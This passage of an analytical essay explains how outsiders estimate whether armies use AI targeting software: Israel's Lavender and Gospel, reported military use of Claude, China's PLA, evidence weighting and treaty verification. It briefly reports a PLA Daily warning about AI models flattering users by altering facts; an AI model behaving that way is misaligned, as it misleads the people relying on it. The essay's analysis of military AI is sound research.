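Named officials gave some confirmation. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the military's central computing unit, told a conference that the ground invasion had exhausted the army's own computing resources, so the army had turned to civilian cloud companies. She credited their services, including AI, with "very significant operational effectiveness". Her account explains why the records show a rise when they do, but not which operations the AI affected. Suppliers' engineers could also be witnesses. The defence ministry bought 19,000 hours of Microsoft engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024, enough to occupy about 13 people full time.

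In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged its involvement in the war in Gaza but said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people there, Fortune reported. That September, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft reviewed its own business records but not the customer's content. It said the records supported parts of the story, and it cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry. A supplier can therefore confirm how much of a service an army used without being able to tell what the army used it for.

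### Testing strike tempo

If software finds targets faster than people can, an army that adopts it may strike more of them. +972 compared Israel's campaigns in Gaza, and its totals give these daily rates:

| Campaign | Length in days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
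| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The strike rate was high in 2023, but 2021 is a better test of whether tempo reveals targeting software. The IDF says it first used the Gospel in an operation that year, and Kochavi said that Israel attacked half of the 100 targets a day that the machine generated. Yet the army struck fewer targets a day in 2021 than in 2008–09 or 2012, when it had no such system. An analyst relying on tempo would have suspected such software in 2012 but not in 2021, when it was in use.

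At least three other things could explain the jump in 2023. One is the list of targets that Israel had compiled before the war. +972's sources said that 100 to 200 strikes a day had used up the worthwhile targets in ten days in 2021 and in three weeks in 2014, which implies a stock of roughly 1,000 to 4,000. In 2023 the air force struck 2,687 targets in the first five days by one official count and 3,600 in the first 100 hours by another, probably because the two counts define a target differently. At those rates a stock of that size would have lasted between one and eight days, which fits what 11 officers and officials told Kingsley. The list can explain the first week, but not the 370 to 410 targets a day that Israel struck over the following month.

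Extra staff could explain some of the later rate. Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for new targets, and five officers said that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number each day. If 400 officers each found one target a day, they could have kept up the pace without AI, as long as the old standard of research no longer applied. However, officers told Kingsley that they used AI because there were too many phone calls to track by hand.

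The looser rules probably mattered most. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking militants and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each attack. According to Ynetnews, a senior officer said the army had to delegate approvals usually reserved for senior commanders because it needed to carry out thousands of strikes in a short time. Almost half of the 2,687 early targets were what the army calls "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings, which can be found without AI.

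Abraham's sources said that the army turned to automation because it had decided to target tens of thousands of junior militants, so the policy that raised the number of strikes also created the demand for AI.

A rise in strike tempo is useful evidence of targeting software only when the analyst knows whether staffing and the rules for strikes also changed. Suppose a strike rate triples while staffing and rules stay the same. That might happen in 50% of cases where the army has adopted targeting software and 10% of cases where it has not, a likelihood ratio of 5, which would raise a 20% probability of adoption to 56%. If the army has also relaxed its rules and brought in hundreds of analysts, the rate might triple in 90% of cases with the software and 70% without it. The ratio is then 1.3, and the probability rises only to 24%. Outsiders often learn about the rules long after the strikes,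 in one case more than a year later.

The strike rate can also fall while the software stays in use. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, reported more than 3,500 strikes in the first two weeks of December, about 250 a day, when the Israeli military was crediting its Gospel AI system with many of its targets.

Analysts might learn more from an army's mistakes than from the number of its strikes. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that a militant had once owned. If field investigators found many such victims, they would have evidence that the army was selecting people by matching data. But human analysts working quickly from phone records make the same mistakes, so the victims would not show that a machine had done the matching.

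### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Emil Michael's podcast remark made Axios' report about Claude's use in the Venezuela raid much more credible. On the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, Desmarais mentions reports that the military used Claude in preparing an operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the Brennan Center, the military uses Claude within Maven to analyze targets faster, produce other intelligence and simulate battles. The Pentagon funds Maven openly, but that does not reveal which model it contains.

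| Claim about Claude | Best public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| It ran on classified government networks | Anthropic's own statement | Settled |
| The military used it for staff work in the Iran war | Pentagon officials' descriptions | Nearly settled |
| The military used it in the Venezuela raid | Two anonymous people and Michael's remark | Very likely |
| It helped to analyse targets in Iran | Press reports about Maven | Likely |
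| It proposed a particular target that American forces then struck | None | Open |

Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Desmarais he believed Claude had done "more mundane tasks" in Venezuela and Iran, such as collecting or analysing satellite images, while people interpreted the results. This does not really contradict the reports about targeting, because analysing satellite images is part of finding a target.

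The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave analysts another kind of evidence. The Pentagon refused to accept the company's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The refusal is weak evidence that the Pentagon planned to cross both limits, because Hegseth had already objected in principle to suppliers restricting individual uses. If officials with such plans would refuse the terms 95% of the time, and officials without them 85% of the time, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

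The uses that Anthropic and the military did not dispute may be more informative. In these accounts, Anthropic did not ask the military to stop using Claude for planning, intelligence analysis or recommending targets that a person then reviews. The contract therefore probably allowed these uses, although that does not show that the military used Claude in these ways.

The length of the phase-out is better evidence of adoption, because an office that had only tested Claude could have stopped using it within days. The government gave itself six months, and in July the Air Force Research Laboratory was still asking its contractors where they had installed Anthropic's products. This suggests that units had come to rely on the model, even though Schwarz thought the military was in a "trial phase" with AI models and Anthropic's $200 million agreement was for a two-year prototype.

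Lawsuits can improve the evidence because people who make false statements to a court risk punishment, though governments can ask judges to keep sensitive filings secret. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in California, but that a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation in a parallel case.

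A product's published terms of use are poor evidence that an army is not using it. OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, but the Israeli army had begun buying GPT-4 through Microsoft five months earlier. Poulson reports that Microsoft also let American government customers opt out of some safeguards on OpenAI's models. Gupta cites reports that Anthropic's rules for classified work will differ from those for its standard products.

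It has also become harder to tell which company's model a unit is using. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Oracle to deploy advanced AI on its classified networks. A report that the military used "AI" in a later operation is therefore not enough to conclude that it used Claude.

### Judging anonymous testimony

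Most people who described these systems did so anonymously. Soldiers who discuss targeting can face punishment, so anonymity alone is a weak reason to disbelieve them, but it does prevent readers from checking whether a witness was in a position to know. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts in Abraham's article. Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott, objected that unnamed sources may lack extensive personal knowledge or be biased.

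The number of independent witnesses matters more than the number of articles. The Guardian also reported on Lavender, but The Conversation notes that it relied on the same six sources as +972, so an analyst should treat the two reports as one. Kingsley's witnesses look like a separate group, because the New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, but a few could have spoken to +972 as well.

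Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to target someone. Three officers then say so, and each account is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the officers are independent, their accounts together are 27 times as likely if the claim is true, and the probability rises to 87%. If all three are repeating one story that went round their base, the accounts are only three times as likely, and the probability rises to 43%. The analyst should find out whether the officers served in different units and saw the practice themselves.

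Witnesses are less likely to have invented a practice when its critics and defenders describe it in the same way. Some of Abraham's sources were appalled by Lavender. B. defended it, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, but also said that officers did not have to review its assessments. Journalists still hear disproportionately from people who are upset enough to talk, so the interviews are better evidence that a practice existed than of how common it was.

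### Reading a denial word by word

Organisations' denials are often literally true even if much of the accusation is also true. An analyst can look for the narrowest fact that would make each denial true, then consider which parts of the accusation could still be true.

| Denial | What would make it true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has no "partnership" with the Israeli military | The two have no direct agreement | The military buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft |
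| Lavender is not a list of "confirmed" operatives eligible to attack | Nobody has confirmed the names | Officers attacked people on an unconfirmed list |
| Israeli rules do not let technology identify targets in place of people | The written procedure forbids it | Some units ignored the procedure |
| The Israeli military does not transfer classified information to civilian providers | Officials don't classify the data in question | Civilian servers hold intercepted calls |
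| Microsoft found no evidence of use to harm people | Its review turned up none | The harm involved systems or content that Microsoft did not examine |

The table lists possibilities, and a denial that can be read narrowly may also be true when read broadly. Lawyers at large organisations prefer careful wording even when the organisation has nothing to hide.

The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by "Colonel Yoav", who led an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage that Abraham obtained, the colonel described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The denial could still be true if the army had stopped using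 that system by April 2024, or if it defines "identify" as a decision that only an analyst makes. The colonel was speaking before the controversy and had little reason to invent a scoring system, although he may have exaggerated its success.

The military's descriptions of the Gospel also changed. In November 2023 it called the software a tool to "produce targets at a fast pace", but it later said the Gospel only suggests objects for research and cannot generate targets on its own. Officers had reason to impress the public in the first statement and to play the software down in the second. Analysts can most safely rely on what both statements share, which is that the software makes recommendations and a person is supposed to check them.

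A denial carries more weight if outsiders could prove it false. The Israeli military told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender. If that is right, there should be records from October and November 2023 of officers rejecting targets chosen that way. Publishing even a redacted sample would support the military's denial better than another description of its rules.

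## Combining the evidence into a judgement

An analyst who has collected tenders, budget lines, photographs of wreckage, leaks and denials must combine them into one probability. Counting the same evidence several times is the easiest way to get that probability badly wrong.

In 2021, for example, five news stories reported that Kargu-2 drones might have attacked people in Libya without human control. They came from NPR, on the site of the local station WRVO (2021); the New York Times (copy in the AI Incident Database); Axios, *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021); Live Science, *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*; and The Independent, *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*.

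All five stories quote the same few lines of the UN panel's report, including the phrase "fire, forget and find". Suppose an analyst put the probability of such an attack at 20% and thought each independent story tripled the odds. If the stories only repeat the panel, the odds triple once and the probability rises to 43%. Five independent stories would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability to 98%.

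The right figure is probably not much above 43%. Each repetition might add a little evidence, because editors sometimes drop a story that looks wrong. If the four later stories each multiplied the odds by 1.1, the probability would be 52%. Axios and Live Science also quoted the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, but he was interpreting the panel's words and added no new evidence about the drone.

### Tracing a claim to its first source

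To trace a claim, the analyst writes down who made it, how that person could have known and whom they cite, then does the same for the cited source. The search ends at somebody who saw, measured or recorded the thing, or at a document that cites nobody. Shared wording is a good clue that two accounts have one origin, and shared mistakes are an even better one.

Dates also help show what prompted a story. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a Security Council committee received the report on 18 February and considered it on 5 March. Axios published its story on 29 May. Complex's *Drone Used in Libya May Have Attacked Soldiers Without Human Control* credits the news to an article that Kallenborn wrote in May for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, so the coverage probably followed that commentary rather than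 new information from Libya.

Copies also lose details. In the passage Rešlová reprints, the panel attributed the attacks to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* cut the first half of that phrase, including the "or", and said the UN had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. NPR left out the panel's reference to annex 30, so its readers would not know where to look for more detail.

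People who check the original report can still make mistakes. Utrecht University describes these lines as the report's only reference to the use of such a weapon, but the New York Times quoted another sentence, in which the panel said retreating troops faced harassment from "unmanned combat aerial vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons systems". The "and" in that sentence sounds more certain than the "or" in these lines, and an analyst should record both.

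Repeating a claim doesn't correct a mistake in its original source. WP Tech's *USA o mało nie rozpętały wojny z Chinami* (2026) reports that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for Iran's nuclear weapons programme. WP Tech attributes this to an AI error in the report. Any briefings based on that report would have agreed with one another because they shared a source.

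Once the tracing is done, the analyst gives each first source one likelihood ratio. Everything that descends from that source shares the ratio.

### When finding nothing counts

Finding no trace of a system is strong evidence against its existence only if the system would probably have left a trace and an outsider would probably have seen that trace. If the system exists, the chance of finding a trace is the product of those two probabilities. If false traces are rare, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is roughly one minus that product.

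| What the analyst is looking for | Chance that a trace exists | Chance that an outsider sees it | Probability after finding nothing, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that thousands of soldiers fly in a war | 95% | 90% | 3.5% |
| An unclassified American software purchase | 90% | 80% | 6.5% |
| Targeting software on a closed state's servers | 95% | 5% | 19% |

The closed state also has to train people and pay suppliers, so it leaves about as many traces as the others, but foreigners see few of those traces. The number seen also depends on the analyst's own effort, so someone who searched only in English should enter a very low figure in the third column, whatever the country.

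Several empty searches, each weak evidence on its own, can add up if they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that a system has been fielded, and a fielded system would have a 10% chance of showing up in each of six unrelated places. Finding nothing in any of them would lower the estimate to 12%. But a censor who removes training notices will probably remove repair contracts too. In that case, six empty searches are worth little more than one, which would lower the estimate to only 18%.

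Analysts need to apply the same test when an official assessment is silent. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that armed forces had already used AI in recent conflicts "to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking". Its section on AI does not say that China has fielded AI for these purposes. The section is short and unclassified, and the agencies offer policymakers more in a classified setting, so they might well have left the fact out if they knew it. The omission is therefore about as likely if China has fielded such AI as if it has not, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

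### Deliberate deception

Forgery is an old method of deception. In 1943 British intelligence released a uniformed corpse carrying false letters off the Spanish coast, which helped persuade Germany that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily. No comparable forgery about military AI seems to have become public, and the nearest examples are fake news outlets. The Defense Department's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes two Chinese public relations firms whose websites impersonated real South Korean news organisations.

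Forging video is getting easier, and some armies want the tools. Probasco and colleagues found that China's military, the PLA, had requested an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of fake samples and the ability to replace faces in video and add synthetic voices. It also requested software to detect such fakes. Analysts should therefore try to get the original file of any leaked clip, and a second recording from another angle if one exists.

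Exaggerated demonstrations are better documented. At the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, Chinese firms displayed a model of a fighter that would control "loyal wingman" drones, and aircraft that would release swarms. The US Defense Department judged that the advertised AI features were either hopes or modest functions for narrow tasks. Most of the unmanned systems China advertised still needed people to set fixed targets, fly them remotely or provide extensive inputs. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes a further passage in which officials say China timed online campaigns to its exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, using accounts that posed as Taiwanese citizens and exaggerated what the PLA could do. The Department is a rival of China, but it would usually gain more from overstating Chinese strength, so its scepticism about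 the airshow is more believable.

Governments at war choose what to release partly to sustain morale and foreign support. Early in Russia's 2022 invasion, official Ukrainian accounts promoted the "Ghost of Kyiv", a pilot supposed to have shot down six Russian aircraft. About two months later, Ukraine's air force acknowledged that he was a myth. This is a reason to want a copy of the Zaporizhzhia drone's memory to check Ukraine's account of it, though it doesn't show that the account is false.

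Analysts can allow for deception by asking what a source would have released if its claim were false. An army that has a new system might show it off 60% of the time, and an army that is bluffing might stage the same show 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so the show is only weak evidence that the army has the system. UNIDIR is similarly sceptical of defence contractors' grand claims about AI, which it compares to a malign actor's denials.

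Evidence deserves more weight if faking it would have harmed the state's own interests. Forging the PLA's 9,000 procurement requests would have wasted the time of the Chinese companies the army wanted to attract. The requests also later disappeared from the web, which would be odd if they had been planted to mislead. A single striking tender could still be fake, so a conclusion shouldn't depend on any one notice.

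### Has China fielded AI decision support for targeting?

China is a hard but useful case because the evidence is plentiful at some stages of adoption and nearly absent at others. The claim to test is that by December 2026 at least one ordinary PLA unit had machine-learning software as regular equipment that proposes or ranks targets for an officer, who then decides. Software that only outlines ships in satellite images doesn't count, and neither does a prototype at a military academy.

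The tenders are strong evidence that the PLA wants such software, and units kept requesting it after the period that Probasco and colleagues studied. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. Probasco and colleagues also write that the PLA is "openly experimenting" with AI targeting, but requests don't show that experiments are taking place, and the claim goes beyond their own conclusions.

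Research papers show that people are building the technology. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) reports on a peer-reviewed paper in a PLA academy's journal, the Journal of Space Engineering University. The researchers describe an AI agent that directs a set of analysis tools, and say it shortens the analysis of satellite data and gets past obstacles without human help. The paper is good evidence of research, but it does not show that an operational unit has the agent.

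Officers' articles are mostly about what the PLA ought to do. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg story about the journal China Military Science. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wrote that algorithms should draw up optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. The Ukrainian summary is two steps from the Chinese text, so an analyst would need to check the original before relying on "should". If the word is accurate, it is slightly more likely to have been written if the PLA lacks the software than if it already has it.

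The PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, is also ambiguous. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports its warning about models that alter facts to suit a user's biases. Officers would have reason to write that whether they already worked with language models or had only read about them. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the newspaper can keep its long-standing promise about commanders, but this is a judgement about where the PLA is heading. An earlier review of dozens of Chinese journal articles for CSET found Chinese experts worried about technical obstacles to military AI.

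Patents add little to the judgement. China normally publishes invention patent applications 18 months after filing, so one published in December 2026 describes work from mid-2025 or earlier. Defence patents go through a separate, secret procedure. Universities also file patents to meet targets, whether or not anyone uses the inventions.

Exercise footage shows weapons more clearly than software. A television crew can film an armed robot dog, but a program that proposes targets would appear, at most, as a map on a screen. The Defense Department wrote that the PLA is studying lessons from Ukraine about "AI and unmanned systems which increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training". This could mean that both appear in the exercises or that only unmanned systems do.

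American officials come closest to describing adoption. The Defense Department wrote that, as of 2024, China's defence industry was "researching, developing, and delivering AI capabilities to the PLA". Delivery implies purchase, but the statement covers AI in general rather than a particular system. The department also wrote that the PLA was still developing its doctrine for AI warfare and kept experimenting throughout 2024. This information is about two years old, so the software has had time to mature.

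The newest statement is much bolder. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who told a defence forum in early December that China was creating its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American system that connects sensors to weapons. He said AI was entering it "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Rounds sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, so he has probably seen secret evidence, but he presented none, and his audience wants more defence spending. He also said the integration "is happening", which could also describe testing.

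These American statements are probably not independent of one another, because a senator's briefings and the Pentagon's report draw on the same intelligence agencies. They may not be independent of the tenders either. Probasco and colleagues cite the Pentagon and the 2025 threat assessment, and Pentagon analysts can read Chinese tenders too, so the statements and the tender research could end up being used to confirm each other.

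#### Grading the stages

| Stage | Best evidence | Probability | Confidence in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Tenders, officers' articles | Almost certain | High |
| Research | The satellite-targeting paper | Almost certain | High |
| Purchase | Award notices for decision-support software, "delivering" | Very likely | Moderate |
| Testing | The Pentagon's account of experiments in 2024 | Very likely | Moderate |
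| Fielding | Rounds's remark, time since the purchases | Likely, about 62% | Low |
| Use in operations | None in public | Unlikely, about 37% | Low |

Evidence for interest and purchase is strong because the PLA needs outside companies, and those companies need documents. The purchase evidence leaves the purpose unclear, since an award for "decision support" might pay for logistics software. After delivery, the PLA no longer needs to tell outsiders anything. Almost everything outsiders know about Lavender and Maven came from wars, but the PLA has not fought a large war since 1979, so there are no strikes to examine, no captured computers and no veterans talking to reporters.

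The 62% for fielding starts from a prior of 40%. Probasco and colleagues list American, Israeli and Ukrainian systems of this kind, so the technology is within reach of a capable army. But all three countries have recently been at war, and a peacetime army has less reason to hurry. The evidence then falls into four groups. The probabilities are judgements:

| Evidence | If fielded | If not fielded | Likelihood ratio |
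|---|---|---|---|
| Tenders and award notices | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Chinese military writing that says "should" | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| American officials' statements | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| No manual, training contract or soldier's photograph of such a system in these studies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 2.43, which turns prior odds of 2 to 3, or 40%, into about 1.6 to 1, or 62%. A prior of 25% would give 45%, and a prior of 55% would give 75%. An analyst who treated the Pentagon's report and Rounds's remark as independent, with a ratio of 2 each, would reach 76%. If the officials had mostly relied on the tenders, the ratio for their statements might be only 1.3, and the result would be 51%.

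A military must field the software before using it in a real mission, such as choosing which foreign warships near Taiwan to track as possible targets. If the probability of fielding is 0.62 and a unit with the software would rely on it in such missions 60% of the time, the probability of use is 0.62 × 0.6, or 37%.

### Writing the result

Words like "probably" mean different things to different readers. Heuer described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, gave widely differing percentages for the same phrases. American intelligence agencies therefore have a standard scale, in Intelligence Community Directive 203:

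| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British probability scale has gaps between its bands, so it has no word for a 78% probability, which is "likely" on the American scale. The simplest solution is to print the number beside the word.

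Several probability words in one sentence can mislead. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that Chinese officials "probably fear" the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, and that this fear is "likely driving" China's approach to arms control. If both words mean 70%, there is a 49% chance that the officials are afraid and that their fear is driving the policy. Omitting such words is no better. The Defense Department used none in its statement about "delivering" AI, so readers have to guess how sure it was.

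Confidence is a separate matter from probability. It describes how good the evidence is, and so how far the estimate might move when more arrives. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, and nobody expects to revise it. The 62% for China rests on two groups of documents and some officials' words, and one good leak could move it to 95% or 10%. The American directive tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse "low confidence" with "unlikely". A finished judgement might read:

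> The PLA has probably equipped at least one ordinary unit with AI software that proposes targets for an officer to approve (about 62%, or 45% to 75% depending on the starting assumption). Confidence in the sources is low. They clearly show that the PLA wanted and bought AI decision support, but the evidence that the PLA has fielded it comes from American officials who published no proof.

The analyst should also write down in advance what would change the estimate, so that nobody can reinterpret new evidence to fit the old conclusion:

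| New observation | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|
| A repair or training contract naming targeting software at a combat brigade | 6 | 91% |
| An American official names the system and the unit | 4 | 87% |
| The Pentagon's next report still describes only experiments | 0.5 | 45% |
| A PLA journal complains in 2027 that brigades have no such software | 0.3 | 33% |

Before publication, a colleague should argue the other side, preferably one who disagrees with the judgement. This reviewer sees the claim and the evidence but not the analyst's numbers, and assigns ratios independently. On China, a reviewer who thinks 62% is too low could point out that many of the 2024 tenders had deadlines of three to six months, so the software could have been ready in 2025. One who thinks it is too high could point to the airshow, the small budgets, and the rule in many tenders excluding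 firms that have operated for less than three years.

A good reviewer also looks for hypotheses the analyst missed. The PLA's own institutes might have written the software without a public tender, in which case it would not appear in procurement records. Or the PLA might have fielded the software to units that ignore it. The analyst should publish the objections that survive review and say how much each would change the estimate.

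### Publishing sources or protecting them

Readers can check a judgement only if they can see the evidence. But a government that learns which notice revealed its AI use can stop publishing notices, and a leaker whose document appears in full may go to prison. If the PLA hides its tenders in response, outsiders are less likely to find traces of later AI use, and a search that finds nothing will be even weaker evidence that there is none.

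Withholding the citations, as Probasco and colleagues did, is defensible, but readers who can't inspect the requests have to trust three researchers and a language model's classification. They might reasonably use a likelihood ratio of 1.3 for the procurement evidence where the researchers would use 1.5, which lowers the estimate from 62% to 58%. The secrecy hardly matters to this result, though it would matter a great deal for a claim that depended on one unseen document.

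An analyst can choose a course between publishing the documents in full and withholding them entirely. The analyst can let two or three outside experts read the documents and publish their verdict under their own names. Releasing a cryptographic hash of each file commits the analyst to its contents without revealing them. The analyst can also print the wording but remove the unit and date, or delay publication until the project has ended.

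Analysts should usually publish official records that a government put online, because the government already knows what they contain and the analysts have archived copies. People need more protection than documents, because a soldier's name, posting and shift times can identify them even when an article calls them "an officer". Analysts should therefore remove any detail that does not affect the likelihood ratio. If a detail that makes a witness credible, such as the room they worked in, would also expose them, analysts should leave it out and accept a lower probability.

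## What such inference can do for the verification of an agreement

A 62% estimate is good enough for a paper on China's targeting software, but no government could credibly accuse another of breaking a treaty based on it. Verification, the process by which parties to an agreement check each other's compliance, normally gives them something that outside analysts lack, such as an official declaration to compare with the facts or the right to visit a base. States have not yet agreed on an instrument for autonomous weapons, so how useful outside analysts could be depends partly on its terms.

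### What the Geneva text contains

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted by consensus a report listing elements for a future instrument. In November the CCW's review conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft that instrument. JURIST reported that states will not decide until the drafting ends whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye was ready to join the September consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. It still opposes a binding treaty.

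The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, contains almost nothing on verification. It provides for no inspections, no compulsory declarations and no international body that could investigate a complaint. The UN's transcript of the meeting where the chair presented the final version to governments, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows that he mentioned none of these. The provisions closest to verification changed during 2026, some of them on the second-to-last full day of talks, when the chair explained his revisions in a session transcribed as the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

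| Subject | December 2025 | Early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | States "should" carry one out, and exchanging practices is voluntary | "Must", but in Türkiye's reading only as far as each state's existing obligations go |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that no one could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | The chair deleted the paragraph |
| Understanding what the weapon will do | Testing, guidance and training | Also predictability, reliability and traceability, but no longer explainability |
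| Incidents that may break the law | States "must" have internal mechanisms to investigate and report | Apparently shorter, to avoid "interfering in internal matters" |

The UN makes its transcripts by speech recognition, so a few words may be wrong. The link between the chair's last remark and the paragraph on incidents is an inference from the numbering.

The stronger wording on legal reviews addresses an objection that Reaching Critical Will recorded in January from a few participants, that reviews, testing and training were only recommendations. But a review stays inside the ministry that conducts it. The duty to investigate incidents has the same limit, because an army would report to its own superiors.

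The deleted paragraph matters most to outside analysts. Tenders, budgets and company accounts are evidence about making and buying weapons. If an instrument regulates only use, that evidence cannot reveal a breach until somebody fires the weapon. The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He left the subject for later negotiations, and Germany put on record that it still regards manufacture, stockpiling and transfer as an integral part of those negotiations.

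The definition is more helpful. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. The chair recorded that the group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or main function but had not adopted them. A Kargu-2 with a working autonomous mode would therefore seem to count, whichever mode its crew used in Libya. That would settle only which rules apply, because the text regulates most such weapons rather than banning them.

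The definition also apparently excludes a weapon that attacks only a specific group of targets that soldiers have determined, such as one particular formation. The chair distinguished such a group from a class of targets, within which the weapon itself picks. The definition could therefore cover one of two identical drones and not the other because of what an officer decided before launch, and no examination of the wreckage would show that decision.

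### What an inspector would have to look for

A ban on weapons that target people is the addition many campaigners want most. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed wording for one in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The proposed ban would outlaw systems triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and systems whose target profile represents people.

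Compliance with this ban would depend mostly on software. An inspector would have to read the code or run it on a test bench to learn what a drone does after it recognises a person. Finding "person" in the drone's list of categories does not prove a violation, because a drone designed to avoid pedestrians also has to recognise them. Casualties don't prove one either, since a drone that attacks lorries kills their drivers. A fragmentation warhead is only modest physical evidence, because armies use fragments against radars and unarmoured vehicles as well as people in the open.

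The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, a limit that earlier drafts contained. It warns of cases like a bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying civilians. Outsiders could check this rule better than the ban, because the remains at the scene usually show what the weapon hit. Twenty burnt buses would be harder to explain as recognition errors than one. Code that lists propane tanks as targets, which Ukrainian officials say they found after the Zaporizhzhia attack, would be strong evidence of a breach.

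A requirement of human control is harder to check as a whole, but the December draft breaks it into measures, some of which leave physical traces.

| Measure | Where the evidence would be | Could a wreck show it? |
|---|---|---|
| People can switch the weapon off, or it disables itself | A radio link, a timer or a self-destruct mechanism | Often |
| Limits on area and duration | Settings in memory, and the battery's range | Partly |
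| A limit on the number of attacks | The design, since a drone that blows itself up attacks once | Yes for such drones, no for reusable ones |
| The system cannot significantly change its own mission | The software before and after a flight | Rarely |
| A person assesses whether the attack is lawful | Orders, training records and witnesses | No |

The first row shows how loose wording can keep good evidence from proving a violation. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no external link, so nobody could have recalled them. But the draft accepts self-deactivation instead of a link, so a few lines of code that shut the drone down after 40 minutes might be enough to comply.

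Delegations also argued over the words "as feasible", which the chair's revision attached to the exercise of human judgement. Sri Lanka objected, in another UN transcript, that the phrase could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. An inspector who proved that no one had approved an attack would also have to prove that approval was feasible at that moment, in that sector, and under that much jamming. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, which would require inspectors to judge each army by its own state's standard.

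The Geneva text does not currently cover decision-support systems because its definition centers on selecting a target without a person, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out. A limit on the software might set a minimum time for reviewing each suggestion, or forbid attacks that rest on a score alone. All the evidence would then be procedural: screen logs, staffing and officers' memories. States have so far made this kind of promise without any means of checking it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government offered the other a way to confirm it.

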